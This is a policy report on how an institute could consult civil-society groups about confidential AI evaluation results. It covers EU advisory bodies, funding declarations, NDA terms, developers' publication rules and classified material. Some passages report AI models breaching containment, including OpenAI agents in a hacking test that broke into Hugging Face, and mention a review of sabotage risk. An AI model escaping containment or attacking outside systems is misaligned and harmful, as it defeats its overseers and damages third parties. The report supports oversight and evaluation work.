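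A developer could threaten not to sign the code, but a children's charity had nothing comparable to withhold. When the institute shows a developer's unpublished results to 12 groups, the developer has a similar advantage if the institute depends on its cooperation for the next test. Adding more charities would not change that. If the institute meets the developer privately, it should offer the groups a session without the developer and tell each side that the other's session took place.

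### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

The AI Act created two advisory bodies, one made up of organisations with a stake in the law and the other of independent experts. The European Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The European Commission chose 174 members for the Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications (European Commission, *AI Advisory Forum*). The forum also has five permanent members: the EU's fundamental-rights agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies (FRA, 2026). The law requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, smaller and larger firms.

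It is hard to tell whether it does so. The Commission's page on the forum lists the sectors represented but not the number of members from each, and refers readers to a public register of members. ECNL counted 36 organisations registered as non-profit, or 21% of the 174, and argued that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

That count is based on legal form, which is an imperfect guide to interests. A trade association can be a non-profit and still represent business, while a university may have no commercial aim and not appear in the count. The Act's idea of civil society is also broader than many campaigners'. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 150* includes the "social partners", which covers employers' organisations as well as trade unions. The figure of 36 is therefore a reason to doubt the balance, but academics may make up part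 of the difference.

The forum's members also include the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as well as industry associations such as DigitalEurope, according to the Czech news site Lupa.cz. Their presence widens the range of views, but it also makes the full forum a poor place to discuss one developer's unpublished evaluation, because its competitors would be present. A convener could more sensibly include the forum's non-profit members in the pool of groups it consults.

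On 16 November 2026 the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents the non-commercial side, and an executive of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial side. Both sides therefore share in leading the forum, however many seats each has.

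The members adopted rules of procedure at the same meeting. ECNL had argued in July that the forum's fairness would depend heavily on these rules, on how members vote and on who sits in the working groups. The Commission's announcement describes the rules only as a framework for how the forum functions and takes decisions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for advice. Members can advise on both policy subjects without access to a particular model's secret results.

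The forum's members probably have a duty of secrecy, although the Commission's announcements about the forum do not mention one. The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* (2020), for a different expert group, bound members, invited experts and observers to professional secrecy and to the Commission's rules on classified information. The Commission's general rules for expert groups also cover bodies that EU legislation creates, unless that legislation provides otherwise. These rules let officials stop inviting a member who breaches the secrecy duty in the EU treaties.

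The Scientific Panel has 60 members, who serve as individuals for renewable terms of 24 months. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and a proven scientific record. It barred anyone employed by or under contract with a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must sign a confidentiality declaration.

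| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones | 60 |
| Who sits | Stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia | Individuals in a personal capacity |
| Main balance | Commercial and non-commercial interests | Expertise, country and gender |
| Ties to AI providers | Providers can be members | No employment or contract |
| Secrecy | Probably professional secrecy | Professional secrecy, security rules and a signed declaration |
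| Pay | None | Paid for assigned tasks |

The panel reserves seats by nationality. Each of the 27 EU countries and the three other countries in the European Economic Area should have at least one national on the panel, if a qualified person applies, and none may have more than three. Those minimum places make up half the panel. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else. The quotas guarantee a spread of nationalities, but a panel could meet them without including anyone who works with disabled people or migrants.

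Panel members can also seek unpublished company information. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the member leading a task can ask the European Commission to request information from a provider if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, support this. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the lead member and the others assigned to the task see the answer, and they must first declare how they will use the data and keep it safe.

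The panel has already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since.

The panel is strong on expertise and independence, while the forum represents a wide range of interests. Neither was set up to show unpublished results to the people those results concern. A convener can combine the panel's signed declarations and ban on ties to developers with the forum's mix of organisations.

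### Funding ties and how to declare them

A group can look independent and still rely on a developer's money. The Scientific Panel's application form is a useful model for finding this out. Applicants must declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, legal work, seats on governing bodies and research support, including support in kind, from the past five years. They must also declare relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

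A "yes" on such a form does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Under the Commission's general rules, officials are to weigh the type and size of the interest and how far it might influence the applicant's advice. They can then reject the applicant, keep them out of particular discussions, or appoint them openly as the representative of an interest instead of as an independent expert.

These checks apply to individuals who are supposed to act independently. Organisations need only join the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of bodies that try to influence its policies, and they lose their place if they are no longer registered. Registration makes an organisation easier to look up, but it does not require officials to ask whether a developer funds it.

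For a confidential consultation, one short form could cover both the group and the two people it sends. It should be short, because small groups have little staff time, and should ask about:

- money over the past five years from any frontier developer, its founders or a foundation they control, both as an amount and as a share of the group's income
- free products or computing time from a developer
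- grants or contracts under negotiation
- the two readers' own jobs, shares and board seats, and those of close family
- lawsuits or formal complaints involving the developer or the convener

The form should cover rival developers as well. A group that depends on a competitor's funding has a reason to find fault with the model, and the competitor would want the confidential material the group reads.

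Three invented cases show how the institute might use the answers. A consumer body with an annual income of £1 million received £20,000 from the developer for a conference two years ago. That is 2% of one year's income, so the institute can note it and let the body take part. A safety organisation gets 40% of its income from a foundation whose founder owns a large stake in a rival developer. It can attend, but it should not be the only group with technical expertise, and it does not need to know the release date. A charity is currently negotiating a grant from the developer, so the institute should choose another charity. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and the convener should settle them before it sees any groups' names.

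Opposition to a developer is not a conflict of interest. The Scientific Panel's members must be impartial because they advise as independent experts, but a convener invites a campaign group partly to hear its views. Requiring every group to be impartial would exclude the developer's critics and make the consultation less balanced.

The Commission publishes its panel members' declarations, and a convener could publish the groups' declarations in its final report. It should show them to the other participants at the start, since people can weigh an argument better when they know who funds the speaker.

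### Whether a group can speak for others

Hardly any group can claim to speak for everyone a decision affects, but many can support a narrower claim. A trade union with elected officers has a mandate from its members on workplace matters. A charity may have no mandate but can report what 5,000 callers told its helpline last year. A research institute can only offer its findings. The convener should ask each group which kind of claim it is making and what supports it.

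The Commission's rules similarly distinguish between individuals who act for themselves, individuals who represent an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations that sit in their own name. Seats that seem to represent a whole population often represent only part of it. For example, the only Czech representative on the Advisory Forum is the head of the country's AI association, according to Lupa.cz. He intends to represent the association's members and the Czech AI sector, and wants the experience of Czech companies, public bodies and schools to be heard. Czech tenants or patients might have different priorities.

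Secrecy weakens even a good mandate by limiting what representatives can discuss with their members. ERGO's claim to be representative rests on its member organisations across Europe. In ordinary policy work its representative can ask them what they think, but under an NDA the representative could not describe an unpublished result to them. The convener can reduce this problem by sending the group questions that reveal nothing secret a week or two before the session. It might ask, for instance, how people have used chatbots to deceive or threaten the group's members. The group can discuss such questions freely with its members, and the people reading the results on its behalf can bring the answers to the session.

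The convener also has to describe the outcome accurately. If nine of 12 groups oppose a release, nobody should report that three-quarters of civil society opposes it, because the convener chose the categories and gave each group one seat regardless of size. Similarly, the convener should not write that it "consulted disabled people" when it consulted one organisation.

### Filling a 12-seat table

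In the invented example, 80 groups joined the institute's pool through an open call last year. The institute wants to know which harms its tests missed, and it knows that the model's safeguards work less well in some languages. It could divide the seats like this.

| Seats | Who fills them | How the institute chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Groups helping victims of domestic abuse or fraud | Lottery within each of the two fields |
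| 2 | Groups working with speakers of minority languages | Lottery |
| 1 | A children's organisation | Lottery |
| 1 | A disabled people's organisation | Lottery |
| 1 | A trade union | Nomination by the national union federation |
| 1 | A consumer body | Lottery |
| 2 | Groups that have publicly opposed the institute or the release of such models | Nomination by a coalition of critics |
| 1 | A safety organisation with technical staff | Invitation, against published criteria |
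| 1 | A group that has argued the institute forgot its constituency | Lottery among those that make a good case |

Eight of the seats are mainly for representing affected people. If eight of the 80 groups work with minority-language speakers and two seats are reserved for such groups, each has a one-in-four chance of getting one of those two seats.

The critics nominate their own two groups because the institute might otherwise choose the mildest critics. Some of the other ten groups may also be critical, but the institute does not have to count on that. The institute picks only the safety organisation directly, since the consultation needs a group that can follow the method in detail and few in the pool are likely to qualify. It should check that organisation's funding with particular care.

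Coverage also depends on which two people each group sends. A director may know the policy debate, while the person who answers the helpline knows how offenders word their requests. Under the Commission's rules, organisations are responsible for sending highly expert representatives, and officials can refuse a nominee if they can justify it. The institute could ask that at least one of the two works directly with the people affected.

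Some groups will decline. If a group drawn by lot declines, the institute draws another from the same category. If a critical group declines, the institute asks the coalition for another name. It should record how many groups refuse and why. If every critical group refuses to sign the NDA, the institute can change the terms, or leave the two seats empty and say so in its report. It should not give the seats to friendlier groups and still describe the consultation as balanced.

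The institute should publish the categories and the selection method before the sessions. It can publish the groups' names afterwards, or earlier if the groups agree and the consultation's existence is not secret. The European Ombudsman recommended changes to the Commission's expert groups so that the public could learn whose views had influenced the Commission. Readers of the institute's report would need the names for the same reason, and groups that were not drawn could use them to check that the institute kept to its categories.

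## Writing confidentiality terms for company material

The 12 groups in the invented example need a confidentiality agreement. The institute runs the consultation, but much of the file belongs to the developer, which will probably want the terms it already uses with evaluators. Developers wrote those terms for organisations that test models, so a group that only reads and comments should not sign them unchanged.

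### Why a trade secret can also be safety evidence

Developers call evaluation material commercially sensitive mainly because it can contain trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a developer has a reason to insist on an NDA even for material it isn't very worried about. If it shows a file to 24 people who haven't agreed to keep it confidential, it may struggle to argue later that it took reasonable steps.

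Test results show what a model can do, but the records behind them also give clues to how the developer built it. A rival could study the model's written reasoning for signs of its training methods, or train its own model on the text. For a critic, the same reasoning may be the best evidence of whether the model broke a rule knowingly or by accident. Records of a model working on one task for a very long time would show a rival how advanced the developer's work is, and show a critic how long the model can act without a person stepping in.

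*Frontier AI Auditing* treats many safety details as legitimately confidential and in need of expert interpretation, which is a reason to let outsiders see them in confidence. A developer's claim to secrecy is strongest for how it built the model, because a critic can often judge the danger without that information. The claim is much weaker for what the model did and whom it affected. Some records contain both kinds of information, and the parties then argue over who decides what to redact.

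### What developers let outsiders publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Yet as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the talks covered having company employees observe the evaluators and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

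Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

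Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people close to a negotiation often want to influence it, but OpenAI had already published contract terms that fit much of their account. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and the contract excerpts require its written approval before publication. OpenAI's later reply may reflect a change of policy, but it may also mean less than it seems to. If a contract defines nearly everything as confidential, a company that can redact confidential material hardly needs to approve the full text.

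On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR published reviews on 20 October and 5 November of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

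Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier have the least access, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR's tier adds employee-like access. The biology evaluator SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it is currently reviewing one chapter of a risk report. That work is closer to what a consulted group does than anything METR does inside the company.

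Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators are still learning how its models work and building a relationship with the company. An unfamiliar reader might reveal something sensitive without realising it, but one who has seen only a summary has far fewer secrets to reveal. The company can deal with mistakes by checking a draft, so it doesn't need a veto. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, a critique on the legal site Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all.

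Developers' own survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index show what was normal before these talks. The index relies partly on those answers.

| Developer | Terms for publishing outside findings, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Evaluators may publish tests of the released model freely, but need approval for findings from before release |
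| Google DeepMind | Google's own specialists write the reports, and the index lists no right to publish |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | The index found no mention of outside testing |

Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but the only evaluator the index names for it is an academy under a Chinese government ministry, which may be reluctant to embarrass the company. In an earlier Future of Life Institute survey, from July 2025, the company, then called Zhipu AI, also ticked a box promising to reproduce an independent report without redactions. It added that it "intended" to share its model and preferred not to name the organisations, so nobody outside could check whether it kept the promise.

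OpenAI's answer matters most for a consulted group. OpenAI lets people freely publish results from tests that anyone could run on a released model, but a consulted group sees only unpublished results from before release. OpenAI said in the July survey that such results were under NDA or needed prior approval, and that it had the final say over which excerpts went into its own safety reports. A group offered "OpenAI's standard terms" would therefore be bound by these restrictions.

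### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how such terms work in practice. It reviews an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine what the agents had done. The three reported their findings and the conditions they worked under.

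The reviewers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded other questions, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The reviewers planned to spend two days at the company but spent six. During their first two visits, they had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 records from a broader search, including some they had already seen.

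The reviewers had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage in a joint project. They learned from the extra data on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the one directing much of the work. A group that reads one summary in one afternoon could easily make a similar mistake and never find out. The agreement should let groups ask for missing material and comment again after they receive it.

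OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the reviewers publish a high-level description of the scope and terms, but it could redact any other non-public information from the published report. The reviewers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual-property reasons, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed part of some agents' names and some figures about the length of the records.

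According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Noting cuts is far more useful than leaving them unmarked, though readers still have to trust the reviewers' view of what was important.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. In a footnote, the reviewers wrote that they wanted to protect METR's relationships with developers and knew their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. They said this affected judgement calls while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stood by their substantive claims and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

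Few reviewers admit to this sort of pressure, and the admission makes the report more credible, but outsiders still cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter without it. A trade union needs a developer's goodwill less than METR does, but it may still want to be invited to the next consultation. The invented institute in the example fills most seats by lot, which can reduce that pressure. It can also promise in the agreement that it will not remove a group from the pool for its criticism.

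### Which evaluator terms suit a group that only comments

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, and the total later passed 200. They wanted five things from developers: independent evaluators with full editorial control, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as highly privileged employees.

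The independence condition is already causing trouble for evaluators. It excludes organisations that have other significant business with the developer, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Most charities and unions would easily meet the condition. They should ask for the editorial control that goes with it, since a group's comments are worth little if the developer can rewrite them.

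Consulted groups can also borrow the signatories' demand that evaluators be free to explain how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company staff's. In the invented example, where nine of 12 groups oppose release, the groups could then publish that split, and the institute could not present them as unanimous.

The condition on openness would limit the scope of NDAs and allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Those five grounds would work just as well for comments as for test reports. The signatories also want evaluators to have direct contact with a company's board. If twelve groups are consulted, they need a guarantee that whoever decides on the release will receive their comments unedited, but they do not each need to meet the directors.

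Protection from retaliatory lawsuits suits every group, while guaranteed funding matters mainly to evaluators that depend on this work for income. Employee-level access suits almost no consulted group, because it would bring heavy security duties and expose readers to secrets they would have to avoid mentioning for years. A group that only comments is usually better off with less access so that it can speak more freely.

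Consulted groups should ask for a term in their agreement that commits the company to record, by a set date, which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI kept a record of this kind for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Before releasing it, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods for estimating the worst misuse, without having them repeat the tests. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI then documented its response to the recommendations.

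### What is secret, who may see it and for how long

The wordings below are illustrations, and a lawyer would need to adapt them. In each row, the narrow wording restricts the group less.

| Clause | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as confidential | Documents that the developer has marked confidential, with a reason | Any information about the developer, plus the group's own notes and this agreement |
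| Who may see it | The two readers, and any colleagues or lawyers they need who sign the same terms | The two named readers only |
| When secrecy ends | On release of the model or after six months, whichever comes first, except for listed items | When the developer agrees in writing |
| Public statements | The group may state that it took part, what the institute asked and what it advised | The group will not mention the consultation |
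| Redactions | The developer may propose cuts on listed grounds within five working days | The group will publish nothing without the developer's written approval |
| Regulators | Nothing in this agreement limits reports to a public authority | The group will raise concerns only with the developer |
| Court demands | The group will warn the developer if the law allows, and may then comply | The group will oppose any demand at its own expense |
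| Penalties | The group pays for proven loss from deliberate or reckless disclosure, up to £10,000 | The group pays £100,000 for each disclosure, plus any further loss |

The definition of confidential information matters most, because every other clause depends on it. One of OpenAI's published excerpts is close to the broad wording, covering any information about the company that the other party receives, the other party's own work for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement. Such a definition favours the developer, which does not have to decide in advance what it needs to protect. If a consumer body signed it, the criticism it wrote for the consultation could itself be confidential.

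Defining confidential material as marked documents only favours the group, but it also helps the developer, because readers know exactly what to guard. People also reveal things in conversation, so the terms could give the developer two working days after a session to list in writing any spoken remarks it wants kept secret.

The agreement should exclude whatever the group already knew, could learn from public sources or received from someone entitled to share it. OpenAI's excerpts contain similar exclusions, but one applies only if the other party can show that it already had the information, which is hard to do a year later. Before the first session, each group could give the institute a dated note of what it already knows and plans to say about the model. If the developer later accuses a domestic-abuse charity of leaking, the charity can point to the note.

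Limiting access to two named readers favours the developer because fewer people could leak the material, but it can leave a group unable to use what it learns. Its director would have to approve a position without seeing the evidence, and the readers could not consult a colleague who handles the relevant cases. The narrow wording lets them do so once the colleague has signed. The group should keep a list of everyone it brings in and give it to the institute.

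Evaluators can promise more than small civil-society groups can. METR reviews its staff's access periodically and tests or audits its security at least once a year (METR, 2026). A charity with eight employees could not do that, so it should not sign a promise to follow "industry-standard security". It can instead promise specific things, such as reading the file only on the institute's premises.

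A developer might also ask readers not to advise on a rival's model, by analogy with the ban on simultaneous work that came up in the October talks. Groups should refuse. An evaluator with hundreds of staff could divide them between developers, but a small disability organisation may have only one person who follows AI. If she accepted the restriction, her organisation would have no one to advise on other developers' models.

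Under another of OpenAI's excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Many contracts set longer terms, but two years is a long time for an AI model. In the invented example, the developer plans to release the model a month after the groups read the file. Under a two-year term, the public would have been using the model for 23 months before the groups could discuss what they had read.

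The exception for trade secrets can last much longer, because the group cannot know whether the developer still guards the information or has shared it widely. A fair compromise is to end secrecy on release, except for items the developer lists by name. The developer would have to renew the list every six months with a reason for each item, and anything it left out would stop being confidential. A safeguard weakness would stay on the list until the developer fixed it.

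### What the group may say, and who makes the cuts

A ban on mentioning the consultation favours a developer or institute that wants to announce it first and in its own words. OpenAI's excerpts make the terms of the agreement confidential, but the company let METR and Redwood describe theirs in outline, so developers can accept some openness.

At a minimum, each group should be free to publish a statement like this: "We read a confidential summary and advised against release on the planned date. Our agreement prevents us from giving all our reasons." This gives an attacker no useful information, but it stops anyone from using the group's name as an endorsement. If the consultation itself has to stay secret for a while, the agreement should set a date when the groups can speak.

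The agreement should not contain a promise to avoid criticising the developer. Such a clause protects the developer's reputation and no secret at all.

A requirement for written approval favours the developer even if it never refuses, because it can delay its answer and a group that wants to comment before release has only weeks. Under the narrow wording, the developer has five working days to propose cuts, and the group may publish if it hears nothing. The developer can also point out factual errors, but the group decides whether to correct them.

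The agreement also has to limit the reasons a developer can cut a group's comments. The AI Evaluator Forum's five grounds are a good start, but one of them, "intellectual property", could cover almost anything in an evaluation file. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more specific. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact. A consulted group would see little such material, so a developer that accepted those grounds would have few reasons to cut the group's comments.

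Someone has to settle disputes. A retired judge or an official from another regulator could do this better than the institute, which may need the developer's cooperation for its next test. The parties would have to name that person before the sessions, and he or she would have to be able to decide within two days. Whoever decides, the group should be able to mark each cut and say publicly that it disagrees. METR has a similar right at Anthropic.

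METR has also shown that outsiders can check a developer's redactions. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted text of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and METR's public review discussed both the redactions and the argument. METR published reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how they differed. The institute could use the same method with little effort by letting one technically strong group compare the full file with the summary the other groups will read, and tell those groups whether the summary omits anything that would change their advice.

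### Regulators, courts and penalties

A group might read something so serious that it wants to warn a regulator, but under the broad wording it could complain only to the developer, which already knows. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reports a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described this problem. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

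OpenAI replied that its staff had an anonymous hotline and could reach a safety committee that included board members. It also warned that unauthorised disclosures could benefit malicious actors, including rival countries. This warning is a fair argument against telling a newspaper, but a weak one against telling a regulator in confidence. Members of the consulted groups are in a worse position than the employees were, because they cannot use the company's internal channels and whistleblower laws mostly protect workers.

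The agreement should therefore let a group report to any public authority responsible for safety, security, consumer protection or fundamental rights, without asking or warning the developer first. The group should be able to report dangers as well as breaches of the law. Permission to make disclosures "required by law", which OpenAI's excerpts include, is not enough, because the law seldom requires a charity to report anything about an AI model. If the material is also classified, the group will need a channel that can lawfully receive it.

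A group may also have to disclose material in a lawsuit, even if it doesn't want to. Someone harmed by the model could sue the developer and demand the group's notes to show what the developer knew before release. The developer could also demand them in a dispute with the group. No contract can excuse a group from obeying a court, but the broad wording could require it to pay lawyers to fight the demand first.

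OpenAI's clause falls between the two wordings. It allows disclosure under a court order if the other party makes diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. Those terms are reasonable for a company with a legal department, but a small group should promise only to tell the developer promptly about a demand for disclosure, where the law allows, so that the developer can argue for secrecy in court at its own expense.

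Penalties should be proportionate to what a group can pay. The invented consumer body has an annual income of £1 million. If one of its readers carelessly forwarded a note to five colleagues, that would count as five disclosures under the broad wording, and the body would owe £500,000, half its income for the year, even if all five deleted the note unread. No responsible board would accept that risk to give free advice, so large penalties would leave the institute with only groups that are rich or careless about contracts.

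Under the narrow wording, a group pays only for proven loss, only if it acted deliberately or recklessly, and only up to £10,000. That sum would not deter a group determined to leak, as developers may object, but such a group would also lose its place in the pool and the trust of everyone it works with, and a court could still order it to stop. The group should not be liable for theft by outsiders if it followed the agreed precautions. Even METR, which works with confidential material all year, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

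If the groups sign only with the institute, the developer cannot enforce the agreement unless the agreement gives it that right. The developer may still have a claim under trade-secret law, so the groups should ask it to promise in writing not to sue over any statement the agreement allows.

The idea has a precedent in proposals to protect independent researchers who test AI products without an invitation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven large developers, none of which offered such researchers comprehensive protection. The companies' terms of service exposed researchers to account bans and legal action, so the reviewers proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research. A group whose staff use the developer's chatbot at work should also ask for protection from account bans.

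### When the developer has listed shares

A duty to keep quiet can come from securities law as well as from an NDA. Securities law in most large markets restricts the use of inside information, which broadly means specific, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on a share price if investors knew it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are already listed, and Reuters described the AI companies in the October talks as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major flotations.

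Most evaluation results would probably not qualify. For example, investors might hardly care that safeguards work less well in one language, even if it matters greatly to the people who speak it. But news that a failed safety test would force a listed developer to delay its main product could well qualify, as could the release date. Whether something qualifies depends on the country, the company's size and how much investors expect from the model, so the institute should get advice from a securities lawyer on each file.

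If an item qualifies, the readers generally may not trade in the company's shares, encourage anyone else to trade, or pass the information on without a proper reason. These limits apply even if the NDA permits disclosure, so a group whose NDA lets it announce "we advised against release" might still need legal advice before doing so while the release date is secret. A trade union should also keep its two readers out of decisions about its pension fund's investments until the information is public.

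Before the sessions, the institute should ask the developer to identify anything it regards as inside information. The simplest precaution is to leave those items out when the groups can advise without them. If the release date is one of them, the institute can give the groups a deadline for comments instead, although the deadline may hint at the date. If an item has to stay in, the institute should tell the readers in writing what they may not do, record who received the item and when, and tell them as soon as the restriction ends. A developer could call material inside information to silence critics, so it should give its reasons to the institute's lawyer, who can reject them.

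## Handling classified material

An NDA covers secrets that the developer owns and can agree to share. Part of a government's evaluation file may be classified, which means that the law restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The developer and the groups cannot waive that restriction by contract. It also limits who can take part, so the institute in the invented example could not simply give the file to the 12 groups it chose.

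### How classification differs from a contract

Executive Order 13526, of 2009, sets out the US system for classifying information. Officials label information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much they expect its disclosure would harm national security. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, which requires a background investigation, and a government task that requires that particular document. A submarine engineer with a clearance therefore could not read AI test results unrelated to their work.

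Cleared readers sign a government nondisclosure agreement. The terms are the same for everyone and not negotiable, and anyone who does not sign gets no access to the material.

| | Company NDA | Classified material |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms | Both sides, if the group bargains | The government |
| Who may read | Anyone the parties agree on | People with a clearance and a need to know |
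| When secrecy ends | On an agreed date or event | When the government declassifies the material |
| What a breach can cost | Damages and a court order to stop | The clearance, and in some cases up to ten years in prison |
| Who settles disputes | A court or a person both sides name | Officials first, and courts only rarely |

A group that negotiated for five-day redaction limits and a £10,000 cap on damages would get neither for classified material. Readers who later write about the subject may also have to submit their drafts to the government first. The duty of secrecy continues after a leak, so a cleared reader should not confirm a secret even if a newspaper has printed it.

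The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so dangerous information is not automatically classified. If a developer finds that its model can break into a certain kind of network, the finding is a company secret. If a government laboratory tests the same model with tasks based on intelligence about foreign hackers, the tasks will be classified and the scores may be too. Nuclear-weapons design is an exception, because US law treats much of it as restricted as soon as someone writes it down, even in a private company.

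A file that mixes the two kinds of secret therefore needs sorting before anyone applies the test for deciding what to show. US rules already require officials to mark the classification of each paragraph. A convener can ask for those markings and base the consultation on the unclassified paragraphs.

### Who can still attend, and what they can tell their colleagues

A charity worker can apply for a security clearance only if a government body or a cleared contractor sponsors the application. US clearances generally go only to citizens. Investigators ask about debts, drug use and relatives abroad, and the process often takes months.

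Suppose one in ten of the 24 invented readers already had a suitable clearance. The chance that at least one of a group's two readers was cleared would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so only about two of the 12 groups could send anyone. Those two would probably include the safety organisation, which might employ former officials, but not the domestic-abuse charity. A group working with speakers of minority languages could lose good candidates because they were born abroad. Drawing lots for the seats would achieve little if most of the winners could not attend.

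Governments can clear outsiders faster when they want something from them. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of US bank executives one-day clearances to brief them on cyberattacks against their banks. Banks under attack are a special case, but the episode suggests that a government could clear a helpline manager within a month if it thought her advice was worth the effort.

Cleared readers are also limited in what they can share with their own organisation. The narrow wording of the NDA would let them bring in a colleague who signed the same terms, but they cannot discuss classified material with their director, or with a cleared colleague who has no need to know. They may be able to report a conclusion, such as "I advise against release", if officials agree that it reveals nothing classified. The board would then have to adopt a position on the word of one or two employees, or adopt none.

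### The US framework of 2026

A US dispute that began in 2026 shows that the rules for using tests can be kept secret as well as the tests themselves. In May the White House prepared an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government new models for 90 days before release, and the National Security Agency would run classified evaluations. President Trump postponed the signing hours before the planned announcement because he disliked "certain aspects of it", according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

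On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the 90 days to 30. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, developers could find out whether a model was covered, give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access, and then let "trusted partners" use the model before everyone else. As Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out, the order designates the benchmarking as classified but not the framework.

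The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of models. A legal summary on Mondaq warned that companies might still find it hard to refuse, because doing so could damage their reputation and attract national-security scrutiny. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended access to two models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive was issued outside the framework, but it gave developers a reason to take official requests seriously.

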